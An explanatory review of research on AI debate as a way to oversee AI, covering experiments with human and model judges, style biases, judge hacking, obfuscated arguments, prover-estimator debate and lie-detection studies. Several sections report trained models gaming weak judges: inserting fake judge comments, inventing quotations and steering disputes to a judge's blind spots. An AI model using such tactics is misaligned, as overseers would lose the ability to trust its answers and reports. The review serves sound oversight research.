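In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on claims about the COVID-19 pandemic, a subject on which people already have opinions, unlike the plot of a story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued one side or both for three rounds, citing reference sources supplied by the researchers, and judges could ask questions.

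Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, while across 448 consultancies it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was larger for judges with mainstream beliefs, who ended at 71% after debates and 56% after consultancies. Sceptics ended at 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups were about equally accurate before hearing any arguments, so a judge's general outlook was a poor predictor of how well they could judge a particular claim.

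*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, reports an experiment on facts most people know little about. The researchers chose ten scientific and technical achievements, such as supersonic airliners and images of black holes, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it paid for research into them and gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides for three rounds, using up to 100 words per turn.

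These advocates argued from what the model had learned in training, with no hidden document to quote. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976, while the false side maintained that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The false side had to take such an extreme position because the researchers also required it to defend a broader false belief, that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half the judges held the corresponding false belief at the start.

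Each person judged a single session, without looking anything up. Among the 92 who read a debate and decided alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology, and 58.4% were right, which is not clearly better than guessing.

The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is unlikely to be luck, because 19 judges switched to the right answer and only four switched to the wrong one. But with 92 judges, the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so they may have been no better than a coin toss even after the debate. The consultancy group had started ten points higher, and the nine-point gap between the two groups at the end could be due to chance.

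An opponent helped judges in nearly the same way in both experiments. The table shows how many judgments changed in each direction. The percentages for Rahman and colleagues are calculated from the changes they reported in accuracy and in answers.

| Experiment | Procedure | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 17% | 10% |
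| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 18% | 19% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Debate | 21% | 4% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Consultancy | 20% | 23% |

Far fewer people abandoned a right answer in debate than in consultancy, though debate did not correct more mistakes. A lone advocate for a false claim can talk people out of a correct belief, and an opponent who defends the truth gives them a reason to keep it.

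### Why the results differ

Accuracy after a debate ranged from 58% to 88%, and the effect of debate from slightly harmful to very large.

| Experiment | Advocates | What the judge had besides the arguments | No arguments | One advocate | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Writers | Story for 90 seconds, passages from both sides | 72–74% | not tested | 68–72% |
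| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Writers | Story for 5 minutes, passages from both sides | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Quotations | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Citations, own beliefs | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
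| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Claude Opus 4.5 | Own beliefs | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

The hidden story probably accounts for much of the contrast between the first two rows and the others. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had the story and both sides' chosen passages with judges who also had the arguments, so their experiments measured only what the arguments added. When Khan and colleagues' judges went from 60% to 88%, they gained the arguments and the evidence together. Parrish and colleagues' judges also did slightly better with the story, passages and arguments than with the story alone.

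An overseer of advanced AI will often be unable to check an answer alone, so the experiments that hide the story from the judge are more relevant. But they test an easy version of the problem, because a judge who is missing only a document can usually understand the right page once someone points it out. Judges who lack the expertise to follow that page need more help. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their advocates differed from the judges only in access to information, and that stronger models may also differ in reasoning ability.

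The length of the exchange seems to matter less. Parrish and colleagues suspected that one turn was too short, but adding a second made no difference. Khan and colleagues' judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters between rounds or only read the finished transcript, and their best model judges did as well after one or two rounds as after more. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that model judges did equally well with one turn and with two. The main evidence that longer exchanges help comes from Michael and colleagues. In a quarter of the debates their judges got wrong, the judges had stopped after one round, and they might have avoided some of these mistakes by waiting for a reply.

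If later rounds add little, the judge may benefit mainly from hearing both cases rather than from the advocates' replies to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* offers a way to separate the two effects with what it calls double consultancy, in which the judge reads two consultants who argue for opposite answers without responding to each other.

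| Questions | One consultant | Two separate consultants | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, hearing a second case accounted for almost all of debate's advantage over a single consultant. On hard questions, it accounted for a little over half, so rebuttal may be more useful on those questions. The judges were language models, and human judges might use a rebuttal differently.

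The effect of prior beliefs is harder to assess because the experiments that involved them also gave the judge less evidence. In the October 2026 experiment, debate raised accuracy from 62% to 70% among judges with a correct general belief, and from 20% to 44% among those with a false one. The mistaken judges improved more, but most of them still chose the wrong answer. Stronger evidence might have persuaded more of them, or they might have discounted that too.

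### How often the lone advocate is wrong

All the comparisons with consultancy depend on a choice by the experimenters, who made the consultant defend the wrong answer about half the time. Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to show how much this matters. When the consultant was right, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. If q is the share of cases in which the consultant is right, then

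accuracy = q × 0.84 + (1 − q) × 0.37

At q = 0.5, this gives the 60% in the table. It reaches debate's 70% when the consultant is right about 70% of the time. At that point, a judge who accepted every answer would also be right 70% of the time, and with a more reliable consultant, accepting every answer would be more accurate than judging a debate. For Michael and colleagues' human advocates, a similar calculation suggests that consultancy matches debate when the consultant is right roughly 85% of the time, if about half of their consultants were honest. Both figures assume that judges would treat a mostly truthful consultant as they treated one that was wrong half the time. They would probably trust it more, which would make them more accurate overall but easier to fool when it was wrong.

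Debate is therefore most useful when the overseer has little reason to trust the AI. A company whose model is right nine times out of ten could lose accuracy by replacing the model's answers with the verdicts of judges like these. It might still want the debates, because approving every answer would give the model no incentive to keep answering correctly.

Experimenters can also let the lone advocate choose its own answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did this with language models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model solved the problem and defended its solution to a weaker model, the judge, which could also see the problem. In the debates, a critic also read the solution and said whether it agreed. The critic made judges more accurate in three of five pairings of models, so debate's advantage does not depend entirely on forcing a lone advocate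 to defend falsehoods. Without a critic, judges erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions, much as people believe too many lies, and the critic reduced the rate of such endorsements by 7 to 10 percentage points. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, tended instead to reject correct solutions, and the critic helped mainly by getting it to accept more of them. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judges checked solutions less themselves when there was a critic. In one of these pairings, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge had checked the solution in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and 16% to 31% with one.

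## How a dishonest debater can still mislead the judge

An opponent protects the judge from a false argument only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge then recognises it. A persuasive style or a mistaken belief may lead the judge to side with the false argument even after a good rebuttal. Some arguments are so long that an honest opponent knows there is a flaw but cannot say where. The experiments with human judges give little idea of how often these failures would happen, because nobody had trained the advocates to beat those judges.

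### How much an argument's style can change the verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, an October 2026 paper by five researchers at Brown University, reports an experiment on whether style alone can change a verdict. The researchers took four short detective stories with known solutions and had two language models argue over who was guilty. One model accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Each spoke three times, first laying out facts, then making its case and finally replying to the other side. Neither was allowed to invent evidence, and the judges had not read the story.

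The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four styles, each meant to exploit a known bias. One style was wordier and gave an extra reason, one used technical or legal-sounding jargon, one contained fallacies such as false dilemmas, and one rearranged the case to exploit people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. Each style supported the true accusation in half of its debates and the false one in the other half, which separates the effect of style from the effect of being right. With one plain debate per story and two versions of each combination of story, style and side, the four stories produced 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

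Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they picked the right side. The styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 67% of verdicts when it used one of the styles and 50% when its opponent did. The shift is about half of this 17-point difference.

Wordiness had the largest estimated effect (11.1 points), followed by exploiting first impressions (9.2), jargon (7.2) and fallacies (7.1). But only about 75 people judged each style, and none of the four effects was statistically significant on its own, so the experiment cannot show which style is the most dangerous.

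The researchers showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the wordy or jargon-filled style and none switched away. Because of this selection, the 8.6 points probably overstate the average effect of such styles. They may still understate what a trained advocate could do, because training would select winning arguments far more thoroughly.

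The design also favoured the manipulated side by leaving the opponent's replies unchanged from the plain debate, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. The experiment is good evidence that judges do not discount these styles unprompted, but it does not show whether they would after an objection. The cases were also difficult, with only about half of the people who judged a rewritten debate picking the right side. Style probably matters more when the evidence leaves judges undecided.

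Few judges noticed the manipulation. When asked after their verdict, 30% correctly said which side had used a biasing style and 11% correctly named the style. Those who identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the style may have protected them, but some may instead have picked that side because they had already voted against it.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Each story had a fixed order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, which may have differed in difficulty. However, about six in ten judges chose the first speaker in each pair, which suggests a real preference. Carro and colleagues had earlier found that a model judge tended to favour the second speaker. Developers can cancel either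 preference across many verdicts by reversing the order for half of the judges, though any single verdict may still be wrong.

Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This might mean that focusing on physical evidence helps, or that such evidence was more decisive in some stories than in others.

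### How an occasional error becomes a regular loss

A wordy style might influence almost any judge, but an advocate could do more damage by learning what a particular judge gets wrong and making the debate depend on it. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, analysed this kind of judge hacking with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata in a June 2026 paper. In a Cambridge talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) describes advocates steering their arguments towards the judge's blind spots.

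When a debate narrows to one disputed point, the judge's ruling on that point decides the winner. A false answer has to rest on at least one false step, and the advocate who writes the argument chooses which step that is. An honest opponent can find the false step and object, but a judge who has a mistaken belief about that point will reject the correct objection, and the honest side will lose without having made a mistake.

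Suppose a judge is right on 95% of the points that could come up. If the errors are random slips, such as misreading a sentence, the honest side wins 95% of debates whichever point the advocates dispute. But a judge with a systematic error, such as the belief that heavy objects fall faster than light ones in a vacuum, will be wrong whenever the advocates dispute that point.

Now let the dishonest advocate know all of the judge's systematic errors and be able to rest a false answer on any one of n points. It wins if the judge is wrong about at least one of them. If the errors are scattered independently among the points, then

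chance of a dishonest win = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Points the advocate can choose from | Chance of a dishonest win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

If a judge is right 95% of the time on average, a dishonest debater with 14 or more points to choose from wins more often than it loses. To limit the debater's chance of winning to 5% when it has 20 points to choose from, the judge would have to be right 99.7% of the time. The same calculation applies when a dishonest critic attacks a true argument of 20 steps, because the critic can look for a true step that the judge will reject.

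The table is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because real advocates would know less about the judge and many points would not support the answer they had to defend. A false answer may also need several false steps. If it needs two and the honest opponent chooses which to contest, the judge has to be wrong about both, which happens in about one in 400 pairs if the errors are independent. The honest side can also try to correct the judge's belief during the debate.

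A debater can learn in training which errors the judge tends to make, as this strategy requires, because it wins more often when the dispute turns on one of them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts the same effect in AI systems that do safety research. Their remaining mistakes will mostly be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch, and may not resemble the mistakes people make.

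*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* acknowledges that its results show the average case, not the worst case, because the researchers assigned the advocates fixed statements to defend. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider the worst case crucial. It depends on how reliable the judge is on every claim that a dishonest advocate could steer the debate to.

Irving suggests that the structure of a debate could partly reduce the problem, through choices such as when to consult people, whether to allow counter-arguments and how to train the judges. Voudouris proposes juries, which would help if the jurors did not share blind spots.

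### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even a judge without blind spots depends on the honest debater to find the flaw in the dishonest argument. Researchers at OpenAI discovered how hard this can be in debates between people in late 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One expert argued honestly for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

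Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest expert could evade questions or frame the problem so that true statements pointed to the wrong answer. The dishonest expert could also exploit ambiguous words. In one debate, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air inside it and sometimes did not, depending on which part of the argument was under attack. The researchers responded by narrowing each round to one disputed claim and letting the experts cross-examine each other.

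Narrowing works only if the honest side knows which part of the argument is wrong. In the prime-counting example, the opponent could count the primes in each half of the range, so it always knew which half to challenge. Barnes and colleagues describe a version in which neither side can count a large range exactly, although both happen to know the right total. The dishonest side overstates the total slightly and divides the excess between the two halves. Each half looks about right, so the opponent has to guess which one to challenge.

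Suppose such an argument has 1,024 steps, eight of them wrong. After ten random choices between halves, one step is left for the judge to check. The chance that this step is wrong is 8/1,024, or less than 1%. The dishonest side therefore almost always wins, even though both sides know that its conclusion is false.

Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (December 2020) and found that they could construct one for every physics question they were studying. Barnes had met the problem earlier while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that one argument was wrong, because its conclusion would have allowed a perpetual motion machine, but she could not find the faulty step.

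The judge can't safely reject every long argument that the opponent calls flawed, because true arguments can also be long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that there is an error somewhere in one of them. Whether the argument is true or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side trusts and the other does not, and every step the judge checks is probably correct. If unrefuted arguments win, obfuscated ones will win too, but if a vague objection is enough to defeat an argument, many true ones will lose. Barnes and Christiano's own honest arguments ran to around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

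This weakens the theoretical case for debate. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, but they assumed advocates with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if advocates are limited to polynomial time, like the judge, debate can be trusted only for problems in the class MA. That class is similar to NP, except that the checker may use random numbers, so debate loses most of its advantage over checking a single proof.

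The practical evidence is weaker. Barnes and Christiano do not report how often obfuscated arguments fooled judges, and they were unsure how much such arguments help a dishonest expert in free-form debates, where the expert can use simpler tactics. Their explanation of why the problem arises is more persuasive. An expert may know an answer through experience and intuition, but an argument that a layperson can check has to spell out every step. The expert may be no better than anyone else at finding an error in those steps.

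*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same gap in AI systems. If a problem can be broken into steps that people can judge, and the advocates can feasibly write them all out, a debate can settle it with very few human judgments. The honest side then needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem. But a model may have learned a shortcut whose justification in human terms is too long to write out. One idea is to let the opponent set related problems in which it has secretly planted a solution. An advocate that solves them shows that it can handle problems of that kind and is not relying on their difficulty to mislead the judge. The idea works in some of the cases examined and fails in others.

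### What prover-estimator debate solves

Buhl and colleagues set out a safety case in May 2025 that still needed, among other things, a solution to obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate, a partial solution that appeared the same year, removes the requirement that the honest side know where the flaw is.

One advocate, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks one smaller claim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches a question a person can answer.

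Suppose that one claim in a hundred is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can put 99% on each. If the prover says that 99% is too low and bets at those odds, it gains 0.01 on each of the 99 true claims and loses 0.99 on the false one. On average it gains

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The prover could do better only if it knew which claims were true, but then the flaw would no longer be hidden from both sides. An obfuscated argument therefore gives a dishonest prover no advantage.

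The difficulty now lies with true arguments. Suppose all hundred claims are true and a dishonest estimator still gives each a 99% probability. The honest prover has to show that these estimates are too low, but each is off by only one point, and a human judge can hardly tell 99% from 100%. The protocol's guarantee for honest provers therefore assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the estimates do not overturn the conclusion. A long chain of reasoning that fails if any step fails is not stable. Some true answers may have no stable argument, in which case the honest prover may be unable to win.

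The guarantee is also theoretical. It establishes that the honest side has a winning strategy that takes about as much computation as its opponent's, but training might not find that strategy. Critics have questioned whether the result should change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are in practice. The protocol also relies on a person to answer the final question correctly, so it doesn't protect against judge hacking.

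### Whether training produces these tactics

The Brown researchers told their models which styles to use, and the OpenAI experts set out to find weaknesses. The best evidence on what models learn without such instructions comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts on whether each answer was right as the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

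In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. The solver soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge. These fake comments appeared in about 90% of its answers after 30% of the training, and in almost all of them after 60%. The judge also checked less, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

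In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the judge accepted the solution less often. The judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and the solver did not develop the impersonation trick. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. It then stayed near its peak, while the baseline's declined. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who have no correct answers to compare with would not know when to stop training.

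These results depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words for each critique. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think that training for debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Michael, Khan and their colleagues also limited the length of arguments in their debate experiments with people, so their judges had some of the same protection.

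Debaters behaved worse when the judge was weaker. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words, the critic routinely invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to that of the normal judge without a reply, although the solver's replies also became more aggressive, with bold type and capital letters. So an extra round may help more when the judge is weak, even though longer exchanges helped little in the reading comprehension experiments.

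Instructions to be honest had no lasting effect on the critic. Some critics were told at first to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, while others were told to make the strongest case against the solution, but training made both equally adversarial. Training also led solvers that had been told to give wrong answers to go back to solving the problems correctly, because that was the easier way to win. However, an instruction is a mild test, and a model that has learned to deceive might be harder to correct.

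Another test is less encouraging for the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent to provide useful feedback. An honest advocate may therefore recognise the truth and still fail to learn how to persuade the judge.

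Other experiments with model judges found similar problems. Kenton and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues on easier mathematics, in which debate training improved the solver's accuracy but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports that models trained on the verdicts of model judges with no reference answers learn to exploit those verdicts.

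None of these experiments trained advocates against human judges. People might not be fooled by an advocate that impersonates the judge, but they have weaknesses that a model lacks. A preference for length could well affect both people and models, since wordiness had the largest estimated effect on the human judges at Brown. Judges can also work out the answers to mathematics problems independently, but they would have less to check an advocate's claims against on questions of value or research plans.

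### Which of these weaknesses resemble truth bias

Some of these failures look like people's tendency to believe what they are told, which lie detection researchers have documented. DeepMind's weak judge accepted invented quotations much as a listener accepts an ordinary lie. *When does debate help a weak judge?* advises developers to find out whether a judge responds to a critique by checking the solution or treats the critique as testimony. A judge that treats it as testimony trusts the critic by default, so it has only changed which speaker it believes.

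When a judge chooses between two answers, truth bias largely cancels out, but the effect of a persuasive style that only one side uses does not. In the signal detection model, raising a side's share of verdicts from 50% to 58.6% takes an improvement of about 0.31 standard deviations in the impression it makes. The average difference between human speakers' lies and truths is only 0.20 standard deviations. If these figures applied to the same debates, a judge who went by impressions would be right 64% of the time when the honest side used the style, and 47% when the dishonest side did. If both sides used it, the effects might cancel, but the Brown experiment did not test this.

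The base-rate problem is a closer parallel to judge hacking. A lie detection score depends on the mix of lies and truths, and a debate judge's accuracy similarly depends on the mix of disputed points. In a debate, however, the advocates choose the mix.

Obfuscated arguments have no real counterpart in the lie detection experiments, where the liar knows which statements are false. They would mislead even a judge with no truth bias. If true and obfuscated arguments look the same to the judge, d′ for telling them apart is zero, and a more suspicious judge would reject more of both. Cross-examination also cannot expose the flaw if the advocate who wrote the argument does not know where it is.

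## Verifiable quotes and other checkable evidence

Many false arguments contain a mistake that somebody can find by looking up a fact or opening a document. Most people who catch a lie outside the laboratory say they caught it this way. In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how. Most had heard the truth from somebody else, found physical evidence, noticed a conflict with something they already knew, or received a confession. Only about 2% had relied on the liar's words and behaviour alone.

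Later studies mostly agree, according to *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021). Across the four studies available in 2019, 82% of the clues people mentioned came from outside the liar's behaviour, although Sánchez and Masip (2020) did not find such a majority. People may misremember how they caught a lie, so Sánchez and colleagues also asked 25 students to report each lie when they detected it, over a period of ten weeks. They reported 67 lies, 41 of which they had discovered without suspecting anything beforehand. Of the 58 clues behind those 41 discoveries, 48 came from outside the liar's behaviour. When the students did suspect a lie, about a third of the strategies they tried involved watching or provoking the liar's behaviour. Searches for other information made up 16 of the 27 strategies they found useful and three of the 13 they did not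 find useful.

Such studies cannot show how many lies people miss, because nobody reports a lie that they still believe. The wording of the question also affects the result. In another experiment, researchers asked some students how they had discovered a lie and others how they had come to suspect one. Only 1% of the first group cited the liar's behaviour, compared with 43% of the second. Behaviour may therefore prompt people to look for evidence, even though it seldom confirms the lie.

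### Judges who know the context

Judges in laboratory studies normally have no outside evidence. Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) gave some judges background knowledge relevant to the speaker's statements. Across eight experiments, these judges were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for judges who had only the speaker's behaviour. If each group judged lies and truths equally well, d′ was about 1.35 with background knowledge and 0.35 without it. In the earlier example, where one statement in ten is a lie and the judge catches 47% of lies, a d′ of 1.35 would make about 40% of accusations correct, compared with 12% for the average judge.

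Charles Bond and colleagues (2013) tested a different kind of context, the speaker's incentive to lie or tell the truth. Judges who knew only the incentive were right 97% of the time, so the incentives in this experiment must have almost determined who lied. Judges who only watched the speaker were right 51% of the time. Judges who had both the incentive and the speaker to go on were right 76% of the time, which means that watching the speaker led many of them to disregard a much better clue. A judge who reads a fluent argument alongside decisive evidence could make the same mistake.

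Knowing the subject would help the judge of a debate, but knowing the advocates' incentives would not, because both gain by winning. The overseer of an advanced AI system may know little about the subject, in which case someone else has to bring them the evidence.

The judge also has to understand that evidence. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, distinguishes cues, which an observer can count, from content, which is what someone's words assert in a particular situation. The number of details in an alibi is a cue, but whether one of those details fits the train timetable is a question of content that only someone who knows the timetable can answer. Levine advises interviewers to investigate before asking questions, and then to check whatever details they can in the answers.

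*Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) describes a field test at international airports that gives some idea of how much attention to content can add. Ormerod and Dando trained security agents for two weeks, either to look for suspicious behaviour or to question passengers and assess what they said. The agents who watched for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of the mock passengers sent to test them, and the agents who asked questions caught two-thirds. These rates cover only impostors, so they don't show how many honest travellers each group would have accused.

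### The verifiability approach

Interviewers often cannot check a story on the spot. In 2014, Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher proposed a shortcut called the verifiability approach. They reasoned that a story with few details sounds false, but adding details can give investigators more to check. A liar can avoid this problem by offering details that nobody can check, such as a rabbit that ran past while the liar was smoking alone in a park. Honest people have no reason to avoid details that others could confirm.

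*The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) explains how to score a statement. A coder first marks every detail about what the speaker perceived, and about where and when things happened. The coder then classes a detail as verifiable if an identifiable person took part in the event or witnessed it, or if a document, bank card, phone or camera would have recorded it. In one alibi, a student claimed to have bought lunch on campus and mentioned that the person at the counter had said the sandwich would take five minutes. That detail counts as verifiable because investigators could find that person. The coder does not check the details, because the method only measures how many could be checked.

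Two meta-analyses found that honest people give more verifiable details than liars. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) reports a difference of 0.49 standard deviations across 28 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.74. *The Verifiability Approach*, by Palena, Caso and colleagues, reports a difference of 0.42 across 20 comparisons with 1,532 people. If the counts follow bell curves that differ by 0.49 standard deviations, a judge using the best cut-off would classify about 60% of statements correctly. The difference was substantially larger for alibis. It was smaller when speakers had an incentive to appear credible, as advocates in a debate always do.

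Interviewers can also warn speakers that someone will check their details. The warning should encourage honest people to mention witnesses and receipts, which liars cannot safely do. Nahari and colleagues tested this with students who all claimed to have gone about their normal business on campus, though some had stolen an exam. After a warning, honest students gave an average of 17.9 verifiable details and liars 7.0, a difference of 1.14 standard deviations. When Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment with 72 people, the averages were 7.2 and 3.8, and the difference shrank to 0.50 standard deviations. Palena and colleagues also found that the size of this difference depended on whether speakers had been warned.

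The approach has several weaknesses:

- In both exam experiments, the total number of details separated liars from honest students better than the number of verifiable ones did (by 1.56 standard deviations in the original and 0.80 in the repetition). Sorting details by whether someone could check them may therefore add nothing to the simpler rule of judging by detail alone.
- Liars did not fill their stories with uncheckable details, as the theory suggests they might. In the repetition, honest students gave more of those too.
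- Only 46% of the participants in the repetition thought it likely that anyone would check what they wrote, so the warning may not have been a fair test of real checking.
- At least one of the method's three inventors had co-written each of the 13 published reports that a 2020 review found.

The approach also assumes that liars worry about being checked, so it may not apply to language models, which sometimes invent precise references. Actually checking details during training could change this. Suppose that a fabricated detail raises an advocate's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if nobody checks it and lowers it by 50 points if somebody does. Fabrication then helps the advocate on average as long as overseers check fewer than one detail in six. If software can easily check them all, fabrication never helps.

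### How software verifies a quotation

Quotations from a document are the easiest details to check in this way. In the spaceship debate, the check works as follows:

1. The advocate for the fuel answer marks a sentence as a quotation from the story, for example one in which the engineer worries about the tanks.
2. Software searches the story for exactly the same words.
3. If the software finds them, the judge sees the sentence with a mark showing that it is genuine. A sentence without the mark is only the advocate's word.
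4. The advocate explains what the sentence proves. This explanation gets no mark, because the software does not assess meaning.
5. The opponent, who has read the same story, can answer with another passage.

Verifying a quote requires no judgment, so an advocate's persuasiveness cannot affect the result. But the advocates choose which passages the judge sees. In a typical debate in Michael and colleagues' experiment, those passages made up less than 5% of the story.

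Because advocates choose their quotations, a genuine one may prove little. Its value depends on how easily an advocate could have found something similar for a false answer. Imagine that an advocate for the right answer can find a passage that seems to support it in 95% of stories, and an advocate for the wrong answer can do so in 60%. If the two answers are equally likely at the start and a lone advocate produces such a passage, the probability that its answer is right becomes

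0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

With two advocates, the judge also learns from what the other side fails to find. If only one of them produces a passage, and their chances of finding one are independent, the probability that this side is right becomes

(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 0.93

In 57% of stories, however, both sides would find something to quote, so having a quotation would favour neither side. The judge would have to compare what the passages say.

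### Whether quotations make judges more accurate

Quotation-checking software examines only the passages that somebody cites, so it cannot help when the judge never sees the right passage. Many of the mistaken verdicts in the experiments of Michael, Khan and their colleagues occurred because a dishonest consultant withheld that passage or an honest debater failed to quote it.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the quotation check, and no other experiment with human judges appears to have done so. Michael, Khan and their colleagues used verified quotes in both debate and consultancy, so comparing the two procedures doesn't measure the effect of the quotes. To do that, researchers would have to show judges debates with marked quotations, with unmarked ones and with none. They would also have to let the dishonest side fabricate quotations whenever the software was not checking, since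 the check is meant to prevent fabrication.

Parrish and colleagues came closest to testing whether it helps judges to know that a quotation is genuine. Their judges did somewhat better with the story and passages chosen by both sides than with the story alone, which is some evidence that well-chosen passages help. But all of these judges could search the story, so the passages may mainly have saved them time, and the comparison does not test the value of knowing that a quotation is genuine.

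The October 2026 debates about technology differed from the hidden-story debates in three ways that could each explain part of the gap in accuracy. The advocates had no document to quote, many judges began with a related false belief, and each judge took part in only one session.

There is better evidence that advocates will fabricate quotations if they can. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work when the judge was weak. An exact comparison with that work would have exposed every one.

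### When a few checks make the judge less accurate

Checking facts can backfire if the judge can check only some of them. A 2026 experiment tested this on language models, using 106 questions about three fictional continents, each with a page-long description. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, which could not read the description, was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

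Before reaching a verdict, the judge could submit a limited number of claims from the debate to a fact-checker. The fact-checker was another copy of the larger model, and it had the description. It replied that the text supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The table shows how often the dishonest side won.

| Claims the judge could check | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
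| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

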